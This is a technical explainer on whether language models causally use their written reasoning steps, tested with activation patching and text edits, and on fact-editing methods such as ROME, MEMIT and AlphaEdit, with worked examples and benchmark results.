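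The patch at the underlying fact gives a rough estimate of the highest rate the method can reach. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane say the written steps carry about 96% of that effect, but 76.9 is about 93% of 83. Either way, Qwen3-4B clearly relied on most of its steps. The effect had disappeared by layer 20, presumably because later tokens had already received the relevant information from lower layers.

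The run that supplied the patch ends in the target answer, so a flip to that answer may occur because the copied states already contained it.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane emphasise that text edits flipped the answer more often than patches did. Among the steps they tested both ways, 111 led to a flipped answer only after the text edit and 14 only after the patch, a difference of 11.4 percentage points. The difference was 20.2 points on two-hop questions and 6.6 on six-hop questions. They conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its reasoning, most of all on easy questions.

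The gap may arise partly because patching is a weaker intervention than editing the text. Replacing a word changes its hidden states in every layer. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original word in the text and in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. The patch is also incomplete when the two words have different numbers of tokens. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane mention this mismatch, and note that a text edit is visible to the model in a way that a patch is not. Their results show that the two tests can give different answers about the same step, but not that patching is more accurate.

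The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied less on its written steps. Patches flipped 54.8% of its answers, and text edits flipped 67.6%. The share flipped by patches fell from 68.4% at two hops to 29.7% at six, whereas for Qwen3-4B it stayed between 75% and 79%. Two models from one family are too few to establish that larger models depend more on their written steps.

### The CoT Mediation Index

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, used a less demanding criterion but built the random control into the score. They copied hidden states from a run without reasoning into the reasoning tokens of a run with it, and measured the fall in the log-probability of a reference answer, $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$. They then patched the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning and averaged the falls, which gave $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$. Leaving aside small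 floors that suppress noise, the CoT Mediation Index for a layer is

$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}}$$

The index is 0 when the reasoning tokens matter no more than the control tokens, and 1 when only the reasoning tokens matter. A high index doesn't by itself indicate a strong effect. Falls of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.6, but so do falls of 0.0008 and 0.0002, which are too small to affect any answer.

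On 20 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require several pieces of general knowledge, 11 models had average scores across layers ranging from 0.0000 for Qwen3-4B to 0.1230 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.0820 and the much larger phi-4 scored 0.0065. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues attribute this difference to the smaller model's training for reasoning. On 20 school mathematics problems, the scores of DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model, ranged from 0 on five problems to 0.868 on another.

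Sathyanarayanan and colleagues describe low scores as possible "bypass", where the model reaches its answer without using the written reasoning. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 17 of 20 scores were exactly zero and the highest was 0.0092. But the TruthfulQA prompts contained no reasoning, only the phrase "Let's think step by step" followed by an answer. The low scores show that this phrase had little effect, so they are not evidence about whether models use their reasoning.

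The other two sets of prompts did contain reasoning material, but it came from the datasets, not the models. The runs without reasoning were also shorter, so the same position in them can hold an unrelated word. The patch may then insert something irrelevant instead of just removing the step. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues add that a model may process the reasoning in lower layers and move the information elsewhere, in which case patching the step in higher layers would show no effect.

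These differences probably explain why Qwen3-4B scored zero here but relied on about three quarters of its steps in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's test. Their prompts used made-up facts and required the model to write out every intermediate word, whereas many StrategyQA questions draw on facts that a model may already have in its weights.

### Altered sums in GPT-OSS-20B

All of these tests assume that the model uses the same mechanism before and after the intervention. In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found evidence against this assumption when GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, added three-digit numbers. They chose this task because the model might be able to add the numbers without writing out steps, so it may not use the steps it writes. They prepared 256 reasoning chains in the model's usual style, identical except for the numbers. For 111 + 435,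 the central part reads "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546."

In the first experiment, Kang and colleagues changed a digit in the text and checked the next number the model produced. If the second "511" becomes "611", a model that calculates from the text should continue with 641. The model gave the number implied by the change 39.3% of the time on average across five steps, and 21.1% of the time for the step in this example. When the model only had to copy the finished sum into "So the sum is", it copied an altered sum about half the time and otherwise wrote the original. They infer that in at least half of these cases, the model had already determined its answer independently of the chain.

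Their appendix points to a simpler explanation for some of the low rates. The chain states 511 twice, and changing one copy makes the text contradict itself. Changing only the first copy altered the next sum 9.4% of the time, and changing only the second altered it 21.1% of the time. Changing both altered it every time, even though 111 + 400 is not 611. Similarly, the answer shown to the user never changed when Kang and colleagues altered only the last mention of the sum, but it followed the alteration in 99.2% of cases when they altered the last two together. The model seems to rely on the written numbers unless they disagree, in which case it seems to use another source.

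In a second experiment, the model could continue freely after an error. Two annotators sorted 60 continuations, and a language model sorted all 3,072.

| What the model did | Annotators | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added an unnecessary step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
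| Reasoned with the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

One model was given "252 + 500" in place of 252 + 100 and continued with "− 325", which is exactly what it needed to reach the right answer, 427. Kang and colleagues count such repairs as justification, because the model must have had the right answer from somewhere else. Open corrections are harder to classify, because the model may have checked the calculation or may have noticed that the text no longer led to an answer it already had. Kang and colleagues also argue that a common way of scoring text edits, which goes back to Anthropic's *Measuring faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought reasoning*, is misleading. It treats an unchanged final answer as a sign that the model ignored its reasoning, so it counts a careful correction as unfaithful.

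The other experiments examined the model's internals, mainly at the step where the text edit had worked 21.1% of the time. When Kang and colleagues patched hidden states at the altered number instead of changing the text, patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered sum. Patches in earlier or later layers mostly left the original sum. By the later layers, the output was probably already determined. For the early layers, Kang and colleagues propose that the model detects the inconsistency there and then avoids the suspect number, while patches from layer 5 onwards come too late to be checked.

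In a variation, they patched every layer up to a given one. If later tokens detected the error by reading the altered number's early layers, the rate should have stayed low, because those layers now contained the altered number too. Instead, the rate rose as before. This suggests that the model encodes the inconsistency in the altered number's own hidden state, at around layer 4 or 5, and that a patch above that point overwrites this information.

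If the model avoids using the altered number, its attention should change. To test this, Kang and colleagues recorded attention patterns, which determine how much each token reads from each earlier one, on 20 other, unaltered addition problems. They then imposed these patterns on the runs with an altered number, so that information flowed as it does in an ordinary chain. The model gave the altered sum 73.3% of the time. With attention patterns from 20 altered problems, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so freezing attention alone does not explain the increase.

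This is good evidence that the text edit had changed how the model used that step. The evidence for the other steps is less clear. Frozen attention patterns from ordinary runs generally raised the rate. For the copying step, however, frozen patterns from both ordinary and altered runs lowered it, and for the first addition, those from altered runs often led to seemingly random numbers. It is also uncertain what the mark is. Subtracting a direction associated with doubt from the hidden state at layer 12 raised the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, but ordinary and altered states did not differ noticeably along that direction.

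Kang and colleagues conclude that an intervention can change the mechanism it is supposed to measure. A step may drive the answer in an ordinary run but stop doing so once an experimenter alters it, so a text edit that leaves the answer unchanged doesn't show that the model ignored the original step.

### Does the effect extend beyond addition?

The evidence for this conclusion comes from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, and one kind of problem. Kang and colleagues repeated the text edits with other prompts and with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, where most steps either almost always or almost never passed on the change. The DeepSeek model followed altered numbers much more often than GPT-OSS-20B did. They also found a similar pattern across layers for one step under another prompt, but this test again used GPT-OSS-20B.

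Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's results suggest that models don't generally detect altered text and avoid it. If they did, patches in the middle layers should work better than text edits. The patches worked better in GPT-OSS-20B but worse in both Qwen models. Qwen3-4B followed the edited word 88.2% of the time, even though the word contradicted a fact in the prompt.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, also found that answers depend strongly on the written steps, in a different kind of arithmetic. Their problems define letters in terms of one another, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Probes could read the value of A from Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states only 17.9% of the time before the model began to write, but this rose to 100% during the chain. Kudo and colleagues then patched the hidden states of one equation at a time, in blocks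 of four layers, with states from another problem. Patches in the chain often changed the answer to that of the other problem, while patches in the question had little effect.

Their design may somewhat overstate how important the chain is when a model writes freely. They held the rest of the text fixed, so the model could not correct itself. The chain also repeats the equations from the question, so the model could still read them there after a patch to the question. Still, the contrast with GPT-OSS-20B makes sense, because a model that can add 111 and 435 directly has another answer to fall back on, while one that has not worked out A in advance does not. The side effect Kang and colleagues describe is probably strongest where the model has a second way to reach the answer. They suspect that it also occurs in harder tasks, because the individual steps are still easy.

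In open-ended reasoning, an intervention can also change the course of the chain. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that a model may write a deleted step again later. The experiment therefore samples many continuations and repeats the deletion until similar content stops reappearing. Statements that set out a plan were hard to remove but had large effects once they were gone. A single deletion would have made them look unimportant because the model could write them again, which is visible in the text and requires no hidden shift in attention.

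### The written step and the stored fact

A flip to the target shows that the answer depended on the written step in that run, but the model may also have had another source for the answer. If a patch replaces "UAE" with "Qatar" at the written step and the model answers "Qatar", the stored fact may still have supported the original answer, and might have produced it even if the model had written nothing.

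The tests with the clearest results cannot settle this. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used made-up words so that the model could not have learned the facts in training. In the addition problems, the model's alternative to using the written number is to calculate, not to recall a stored fact about a subject.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares the features active when a model answers directly with those active when it reasons in writing. The features common to both accounted for nearly all of the effect on the answer in each case, and removing those that appeared only during written reasoning made no additional difference. The model may therefore use much of the same internal processing in both cases. But these features are activations, and the experiment does not show whether the model computed them from the written step, from facts in its weights, or from both.

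## How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact in the weights

An activation patch lasts for a single run, but a weight edit stays in place for every later prompt. Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test their hypothesis that middle MLP layers store facts. ROME rewrites one fact by changing one matrix. Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer (MEMIT) rewrites thousands of facts by changing matrices in several layers. Newer methods such as AlphaEdit keep most of the procedure and change how it protects the model's other knowledge.

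### An MLP matrix as a memory

In an MLP layer, the first matrix and the nonlinear function turn the input $x$ into an intermediate vector $k = \sigma(W_1 x)$, and the second matrix turns $k$ into the output $v = W_2 k$. The intermediate vector is typically four times as long as the hidden state, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Below, $W$ means $W_2$, the matrix that ROME edits.

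*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) interprets this computation as a lookup. Each row of $W_1$ responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching entry of $k$ measures how strongly the pattern is present. The layer then adds the matching column of $W_2$, and the paper conjectures that this vector represents the tokens likely to follow the pattern. In this picture, each memory belongs to a single neuron.

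ROME relies on an idea from the 1970s, the linear associative memory, in which a matrix $W$ maps each key vector $k$ to a value vector $v$. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) If the columns of $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ are their values, the memory works when $WK \approx V$. If all the keys were at right angles to each other, $W$ could store every pair exactly. But there can't be more such keys than $k$ has entries, and a language model has to store far more pairs than that, so the pairs interfere with each other. The best $W$ is then the one that minimises the total squared error $\lVert WK - V \rVert^2$.

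For the Burj Khalifa, the key would be the intermediate vector at the last token of "Khalifa", and the value would be the layer's output at that token.

### Choosing the key and the value

Suppose an experimenter wants the model to place the Burj Khalifa in Qatar. ROME first computes the key $k_*$ that stands for the subject $s$:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $x_j$ is a short random text generated by the model, $x_j + s$ is that text followed by "Burj Khalifa", and $k(\cdot)$ is the intermediate vector at the last token of the name, in the layer to be edited. Meng and colleagues used layer 18 in GPT-2 XL and $N = 20$ texts, half of them five tokens long and half ten. The key varies with the preceding text, so averaging helps the edit work in different contexts. Without the random texts, the overall score for edits fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

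Next, ROME looks for a value $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new object $o^*$, in this case "Qatar". It starts with a vector $z$, substitutes it for the MLP layer's output at the last subject token, and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\big\Vert\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

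$P_z$ is the model's probabilities with $z$ in place, $P$ is its ordinary probabilities, and $p$ is a prompt such as "The Burj Khalifa is located in". The logarithm term is small when "Qatar" is likely. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far $z$ shifts the model's predictions for $p'$, a prompt of the form "Burj Khalifa is a", and $\beta$ sets how much that shift counts. The search takes at most 20 steps and does not change the model's weights. Its final $z$ is $v_*$.

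The KL term is necessary because the key identifies only the subject, so the edited layer produces $v_*$ whether the sentence turns out to be about the building's location, height or architect. The term doesn't fully protect other facts about the subject. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this "essence drift". In a test of reasoning, an edit to the Burj Khalifa's location could also weaken the model's association of the Burj Khalifa with being the tallest building, and the answer might then change for that reason rather than because of the new location.

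### Inserting the pair

The last step changes $W$ so that $k_*$ retrieves $v_*$, while disturbing the existing pairs as little as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert W'K - V \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad W'k_* = v_*$$

The derivation assumes that training has already made $W$ the best compromise for the old pairs, which means that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. Requiring $W'k_* = v_*$ adds one term to this equation, with a vector $\Lambda$ still to be determined:

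$$W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the old equation from the new one removes $V$. With $C = KK^\top$, what remains is $(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, and therefore

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the value the experimenter wants minus the value the layer currently gives. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the layer gives exactly the wanted value. The change is called "rank-one" because each of its rows is a multiple of the same vector, $C^{-1}k_*$.

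The matrix $C$ describes which directions the old keys tend to point in. The keys themselves are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from the intermediate vectors at 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This gives $C$ only up to a constant factor, which cancels between $\Lambda$ and $C^{-1}k_*$.

A small example shows what $C$ does. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

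This $C$ would arise if the layer had met the key $(1, 0)$ four times and the key $(0, 1)$ once. At present $Wk_* = (1, 1)$, so the value has to change by $(2, 0)$. Since $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, the denominator is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$, and

$$\Lambda = \frac{(2, 0)}{1.25} = (1.6,\ 0), \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 1.6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 1.6 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

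The edited matrix gives $W'k_* = (1.4 + 1.6,\ 1) = (3, 1)$, as required. The old keys now retrieve slightly different values:

| Key | Value before | Value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$, frequent | $(1, 0)$ | $(1.4, 0)$ | 0.4 |
| $(0, 1)$, rare | $(0, 1)$ | $(1.6, 1)$ | 1.6 |

The edit disturbs the frequent key a quarter as much as the rare one. If ROME used the identity matrix for $C$, with no weighting for frequency, the edit would disturb both keys by 1. The total squared disturbance, with each key counted as often as it occurs, would then be $4 \times 1^2 + 1 \times 1^2 = 5$, compared with $4 \times 0.4^2 + 1 \times 1.6^2 = 3.2$ for ROME.

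The edit changes the value for any other key $k$ by $\Lambda$ times the number $k_*^\top C^{-1} k$. Values therefore change most for keys that resemble $k_*$ in unusual directions. Other skyscrapers in Dubai probably have such keys, so they are good cases to check for side effects.

### CounterFact

An edited model might answer "Qatar" only after one particular prompt, or it might start to place every building in Qatar. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, to detect both failures. Each record contains a false fact to write into the model, such as that the American football player Percy Snow, a linebacker, is a goaltender. The facts are false so that the model is unlikely to favour them before the edit.

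With $o^*$ as the new object and $o^c$ as the correct one, the three main scores are:

- **Efficacy score:** the percentage of edits after which $P(o^*) > P(o^c)$ for the prompt used in the edit.
- **Paraphrase score:** the same percentage for rewordings of the prompt, two per record. Some put an unrelated sentence in front.
- **Neighbourhood score:** the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which $P(o^c) > P(o^*)$, as it should be. Each record has ten of these prompts, which for Percy Snow are about other linebackers.

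Efficacy measures whether the edit worked, and the neighbourhood score measures specificity. Meng and colleagues made 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each to a fresh copy of the model.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a network trained to predict weight changes | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
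| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME's neighbourhood score is low mainly because GPT-2 XL doesn't know many of these facts, and the unedited model scores only 78.1. ROME lowered the score by 2.7 points, and plain fine-tuning lowered it by 37.7. Fine-tuning also changed a single MLP matrix, in the layer that had worked best in a search, so the difference comes from how the methods change the weights, not simply from how many they change. In the larger GPT-J, the neighbourhood score was 83.0 without an edit, 78.9 after ROME and 10.3 after fine-tuning.

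The percentages don't show some differences in the strength of the edits. ROME made the new object more likely than the old one by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the prompt used for the edit and 62.7 points on paraphrases.

Meng and colleagues also examined longer texts. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond, although the edit mentioned no lake. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models with 50 different edits. They chose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as text from the limited form of fine-tuning, but found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

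CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts keep the relation and change the subject, so they don't test whether an edit has altered other facts about the original subject. If an edit makes the model place the Burj Khalifa in Qatar, these prompts can show whether it now places the Dubai Mall there too, but not whether it still gives the Burj Khalifa's correct height. An experimenter who edits the fact behind a reasoning step has to check the subject's other properties separately.

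### From one fact to thousands

ROME handles one fact at a time, and repeating it does not scale. In GPT-J it worked well for up to 10 successive edits but deteriorated from 32 onwards. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced the strict requirement $W'k_* = v_*$ with a compromise between old and new pairs. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$ and their desired values as the columns of $V_1$, MEMIT finds the change $\Delta$ that minimises

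$$\lVert (W + \Delta)K_0 - V_0 \rVert^2 + \lVert (W + \Delta)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2$$

where $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold the old pairs. The solution is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$$

$R$ contains the old matrix's errors on the new facts. As in ROME, $\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$ is an average over Wikipedia text, but its scale no longer cancels. $\lambda$ determines how much the old pairs count, as if the layer already held $\lambda$ typical keys. Meng and colleagues set it to 15,000 for GPT-J.

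With one new fact and the numbers from the worked example, taking $C_0 = C$, the update is

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.22 & 0.89 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is ROME's change multiplied by 5/9. The new value is $(2.11, 1)$ instead of $(3, 1)$, and both old keys move less than they did under ROME. A larger $C_0$ would shrink the change further. Meng and colleagues saw the same trade-off in GPT-J, where raising $\lambda$ improved specificity and lowered efficacy. They also found that for small numbers of edits, ROME generalised better to paraphrases than MEMIT but had slightly lower specificity, which they attribute to ROME's strict constraint. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats the two methods as solutions to the same problem, where ROME requires the new fact to hold exactly and MEMIT adds it as one more squared error.

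### Spreading the change over several layers

MEMIT also divides each edit among several layers, so that no single matrix has to change much. Meng and colleagues chose these layers using the variant of causal tracing that prevents MLP layers from responding to a restored state. In GPT-J, blocking that response made the largest difference in layers 3 to 8.

For each fact $i$, MEMIT searches for a hidden state $z_i$ at the last subject token in layer 8 that makes the model produce the new object. It uses gradient descent, as ROME does, but it optimises the whole hidden state where ROME optimises the output of one MLP layer. The gap to close is $z_i - h_i$, where $h_i$ is the current hidden state. MEMIT then works upwards from layer 3. At layer $l$, it asks the MLP layer to add

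$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{z_i - h_i}{8 - l + 1}$$

to its output, and computes the change to that layer's matrix with the batch formula. It runs the model again before moving to the next layer, because the change has altered both the keys above and the remaining gap.

The update to layer 3 should therefore close a sixth of the gap, the update to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which should close all that is left. If every update met its target exactly, each would contribute an equal share. In practice, balancing the new pairs against the old ones makes an update fall short, and the updates to later layers make up some of the difference.

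Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 CounterFact facts into one copy of GPT-J.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME's scores match random guessing between the two objects. Fine-tuning did well on efficacy, but the model's text became so repetitive that Meng and colleagues describe it as a complete failure. With MEMIT, the text stayed about as varied as before. In GPT-NeoX, MEMIT scored 97.2, 82.2 and 70.8 on the three measures.

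MEMIT applies only to facts that fit the pattern of subject, relation and object, such as "The Burj Khalifa is located in the UAE". It also edits them in only one direction. After an edit to "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple", the model may still complete "The CEO of Apple is" with the old name. Meng and colleagues exclude mathematical, spatial, temporal and procedural knowledge. This rules out many reasoning steps, including sums like "111 + 400 = 511" in the addition experiments with GPT-OSS-20B.

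### AlphaEdit

MEMIT weighs errors on old keys against errors on new ones, so each batch of edits does a little damage, which can accumulate until the model stops working. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent the damage by restricting the directions in which an edit may change the matrix. They multiply the change by a matrix $P$ chosen so that $PK_0 = 0$. Then

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 = V_0$$

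and the old keys retrieve exactly what they did before. To find $P$, Fang and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, which are directions at right angles to each other, and keep those that old keys hardly use. These directions make up the null space. Within it, AlphaEdit minimises

$$\lVert (W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2$$

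where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The $\lVert \Delta P \rVert^2$ term keeps the update small, and the term with $K_p$ stops new edits from undoing earlier ones. MEMIT's term for old knowledge has disappeared because the projection is supposed to do its job.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to each model, in batches of 100.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
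|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated these edits and obtained AlphaEdit scores within about a point of the originals. But even with the projection, the neighbourhood score in Llama 3 fell by more than 20 points. The guarantee covers a sample of old keys, and the keys of subjects similar to an edited one presumably lie partly in the directions where AlphaEdit permits changes.

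The guarantee also isn't exact for the sampled keys. In the worked example, $C$ has the eigenvalues 4 and 1. Neither is zero, so no direction is entirely free, and a strict projection would allow no edit at all. If the experimenter counts the rarer direction as free anyway, the edit has to make its whole change there:

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This still gives $W'k_* = (3, 1)$ and leaves the output for the frequent key $(1, 0)$ unchanged, but the output for the rare key now changes by 2. The total squared disturbance is 4, which is worse than ROME's 3.2.

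Real models have the same problem on a smaller scale. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that $K_0K_0^\top$ usually has no eigenvalue of exactly zero, so AlphaEdit treats eigenvalues below a small threshold as zero, and each edit slightly changes the old values. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, this leakage often exceeded MEMIT's. BetaEdit restores the penalty for changing old knowledge and extends the protected directions to cover earlier edits. After 10,000 single edits to the same model, its efficacy was 73.2%, while AlphaEdit's and MEMIT's had fallen to zero. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) lists two other methods, EvoEdit and LOKI, that also adapt the null space for long sequences of edits.

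A test of one reasoning step needs only a few edits, so these limits matter less for it than the choice of model. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit's efficacy was only 45% in Gemma-2-2B and 49% in Phi-3-3.8B. They suspect that Gemma's extra rescaling after each MLP layer breaks the assumption that a change to $W$ adds directly to the hidden state. An edit to such a model could leave the answer unchanged simply because the edit failed, and a test that didn't check efficacy would miss this.

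### Stricter measures of success

CounterFact's scores compare the probabilities of only two answers, the new one and the original. If the edited model gives the new answer "Qatar" a probability of 3%, the original answer "UAE" 2% and "Dubai" 60%, the edit counts as a success. To test reasoning, an experimenter needs to know what the model actually answers.

Liu and colleagues required the new object to be the model's most likely output. After 300 edits to Llama 3 8B, MEMIT reached 99.3% on the prompts used for the edits, but only 61.0% on paraphrases. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, let the edited models generate their answers freely. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to the same model, AlphaEdit succeeded on 94.3% of the original prompts and 39.9% of the paraphrases. Some evaluations instead use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct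 beginning of the answer while the rest is checked. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that teacher forcing inflated the results of every method tested.

A chain of thought rarely repeats the exact wording of an edit, so the scores on paraphrases probably better predict whether the edit will carry over into written reasoning.

Yang and colleagues also argue that earlier studies made fine-tuning look worse than it is. Those studies trained the model on each fact until it was learned, then moved to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues cycled through all the facts in small batches, fine-tuning reached 99.7% on the original CounterFact prompts in Llama 3 8B, but only 33.2% on paraphrases. Overwriting doesn't explain fine-tuning's low neighbourhood score in the ROME experiments, because Meng and colleagues restored the original model after every edit.

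### Where a fact can be written and where it was stored

Meng and colleagues regarded ROME's success as confirmation that middle MLP layers store facts. They tried edits at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, and found that edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best around layer 18, close to the peak in the causal traces. In GPT-J, MEMIT edits to late MLP layers and to attention did considerably worse than edits to the layers identified by causal tracing. These results show that a fact can be written into the middle MLP layers in a form the rest of the model can use.

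A successful edit doesn't show that the old fact was stored in the chosen layer, or only there. ROME's procedure doesn't depend on where the model stored it. ROME searches for any vector $v_*$ that makes the model output "Qatar", and the old values $V$ drop out of the formula for $W'$. The edit replaces the chosen layer's contribution at "Khalifa", but any other layers that supply "UAE" continue to do so, and $v_*$ only has to outweigh them.

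MEMIT can write a fact into a model that did not already store it. Meng and colleagues used it to insert the results of the November 2022 US elections into GPT-J, which was released in 2021 and so could not have learned them in training. The edits had an efficacy of 100% and a paraphrase score of 94%.

A successful edit also does not identify one layer as the only place to change a fact. For GPT-J, ROME edits layer 5 and MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8, and both work for a single fact. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned each module of each layer separately in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Nearly all of these modules, including attention modules, could learn the new facts, although the edits differed in how well they generalised and how much they harmed the model's other abilities.

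This limits what an experimenter can conclude about a reasoning step. If an edit changes the Burj Khalifa's location to Qatar and the model then answers "Qatar" when asked which country has the tallest building, it has probably used the new fact. If it still answers "UAE", the old fact may have survived elsewhere in the weights, or the answer may come from a separate association between the UAE and tall buildings. The new fact may also be stored in the weights but not combined with the other fact the question requires, a failure that CounterFact's three scores do not measure.

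## Editing the fact behind one reasoning step

Editing the fact behind a reasoning step can test whether the model's answer depends on that fact. But an edit might change the Burj Khalifa's location to Spain, and the model might still say the tallest building is in the UAE. In that case, the model may have learned the new location but failed to use it in the longer question. The test therefore needs several checks besides the final answer.

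### The procedure

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, use this example and several of the checks below, although they wanted to improve editing and were not testing reasoning steps. A full test of one step would go as follows:

1. Ask the unedited model the full question and require a direct answer. If it gets the answer wrong, there is no successful internal computation to test.
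2. Turn the reasoning step into a fact triple, here (Burj Khalifa, is located in, UAE).
3. Choose a false object that would change the final answer, and edit the fact. Spain is a better choice than Qatar, because a model that has merely lost track of the building's location might guess another Gulf state.
4. Check the edit on the single fact, in several wordings: "Which country is the Burj Khalifa located in?" Check the other fact too. The model should still name the Burj Khalifa as the tallest building.
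5. Ask the full question in three ways: for a direct answer, with freshly written reasoning, and with the model's original reasoning supplied as text.

The supplied reasoning should stop before the line that states the answer, because small models tend to copy that line. The remaining text still includes the sentence that places the building in the UAE, so the written step conflicts with the edited weights.

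| Direct answer | With new reasoning | With the original reasoning | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Spain | UAE | The direct answer uses the stored fact, but a written sentence overrides it |
| Spain | Spain | Spain | The stored fact determines the answer even when the text contradicts it |
| UAE | Spain | UAE | The model recalls the new fact when it writes about the building by name, but its direct answer does not use it |
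| UAE | UAE | UAE | The new fact does not reach the full question, or the answer comes from somewhere else |

The experimenter also has to read the new reasoning. In the bottom row, if the model writes "The Burj Khalifa is located in Dubai, in the UAE", it has not recalled the edited fact in that wording. If it writes "Spain" and then answers "the UAE", it has recalled the edited fact but given an answer that contradicts it. An answer such as "France" fits none of the rows and suggests that the edit disrupted the computation.

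### Which steps contain a fact to edit

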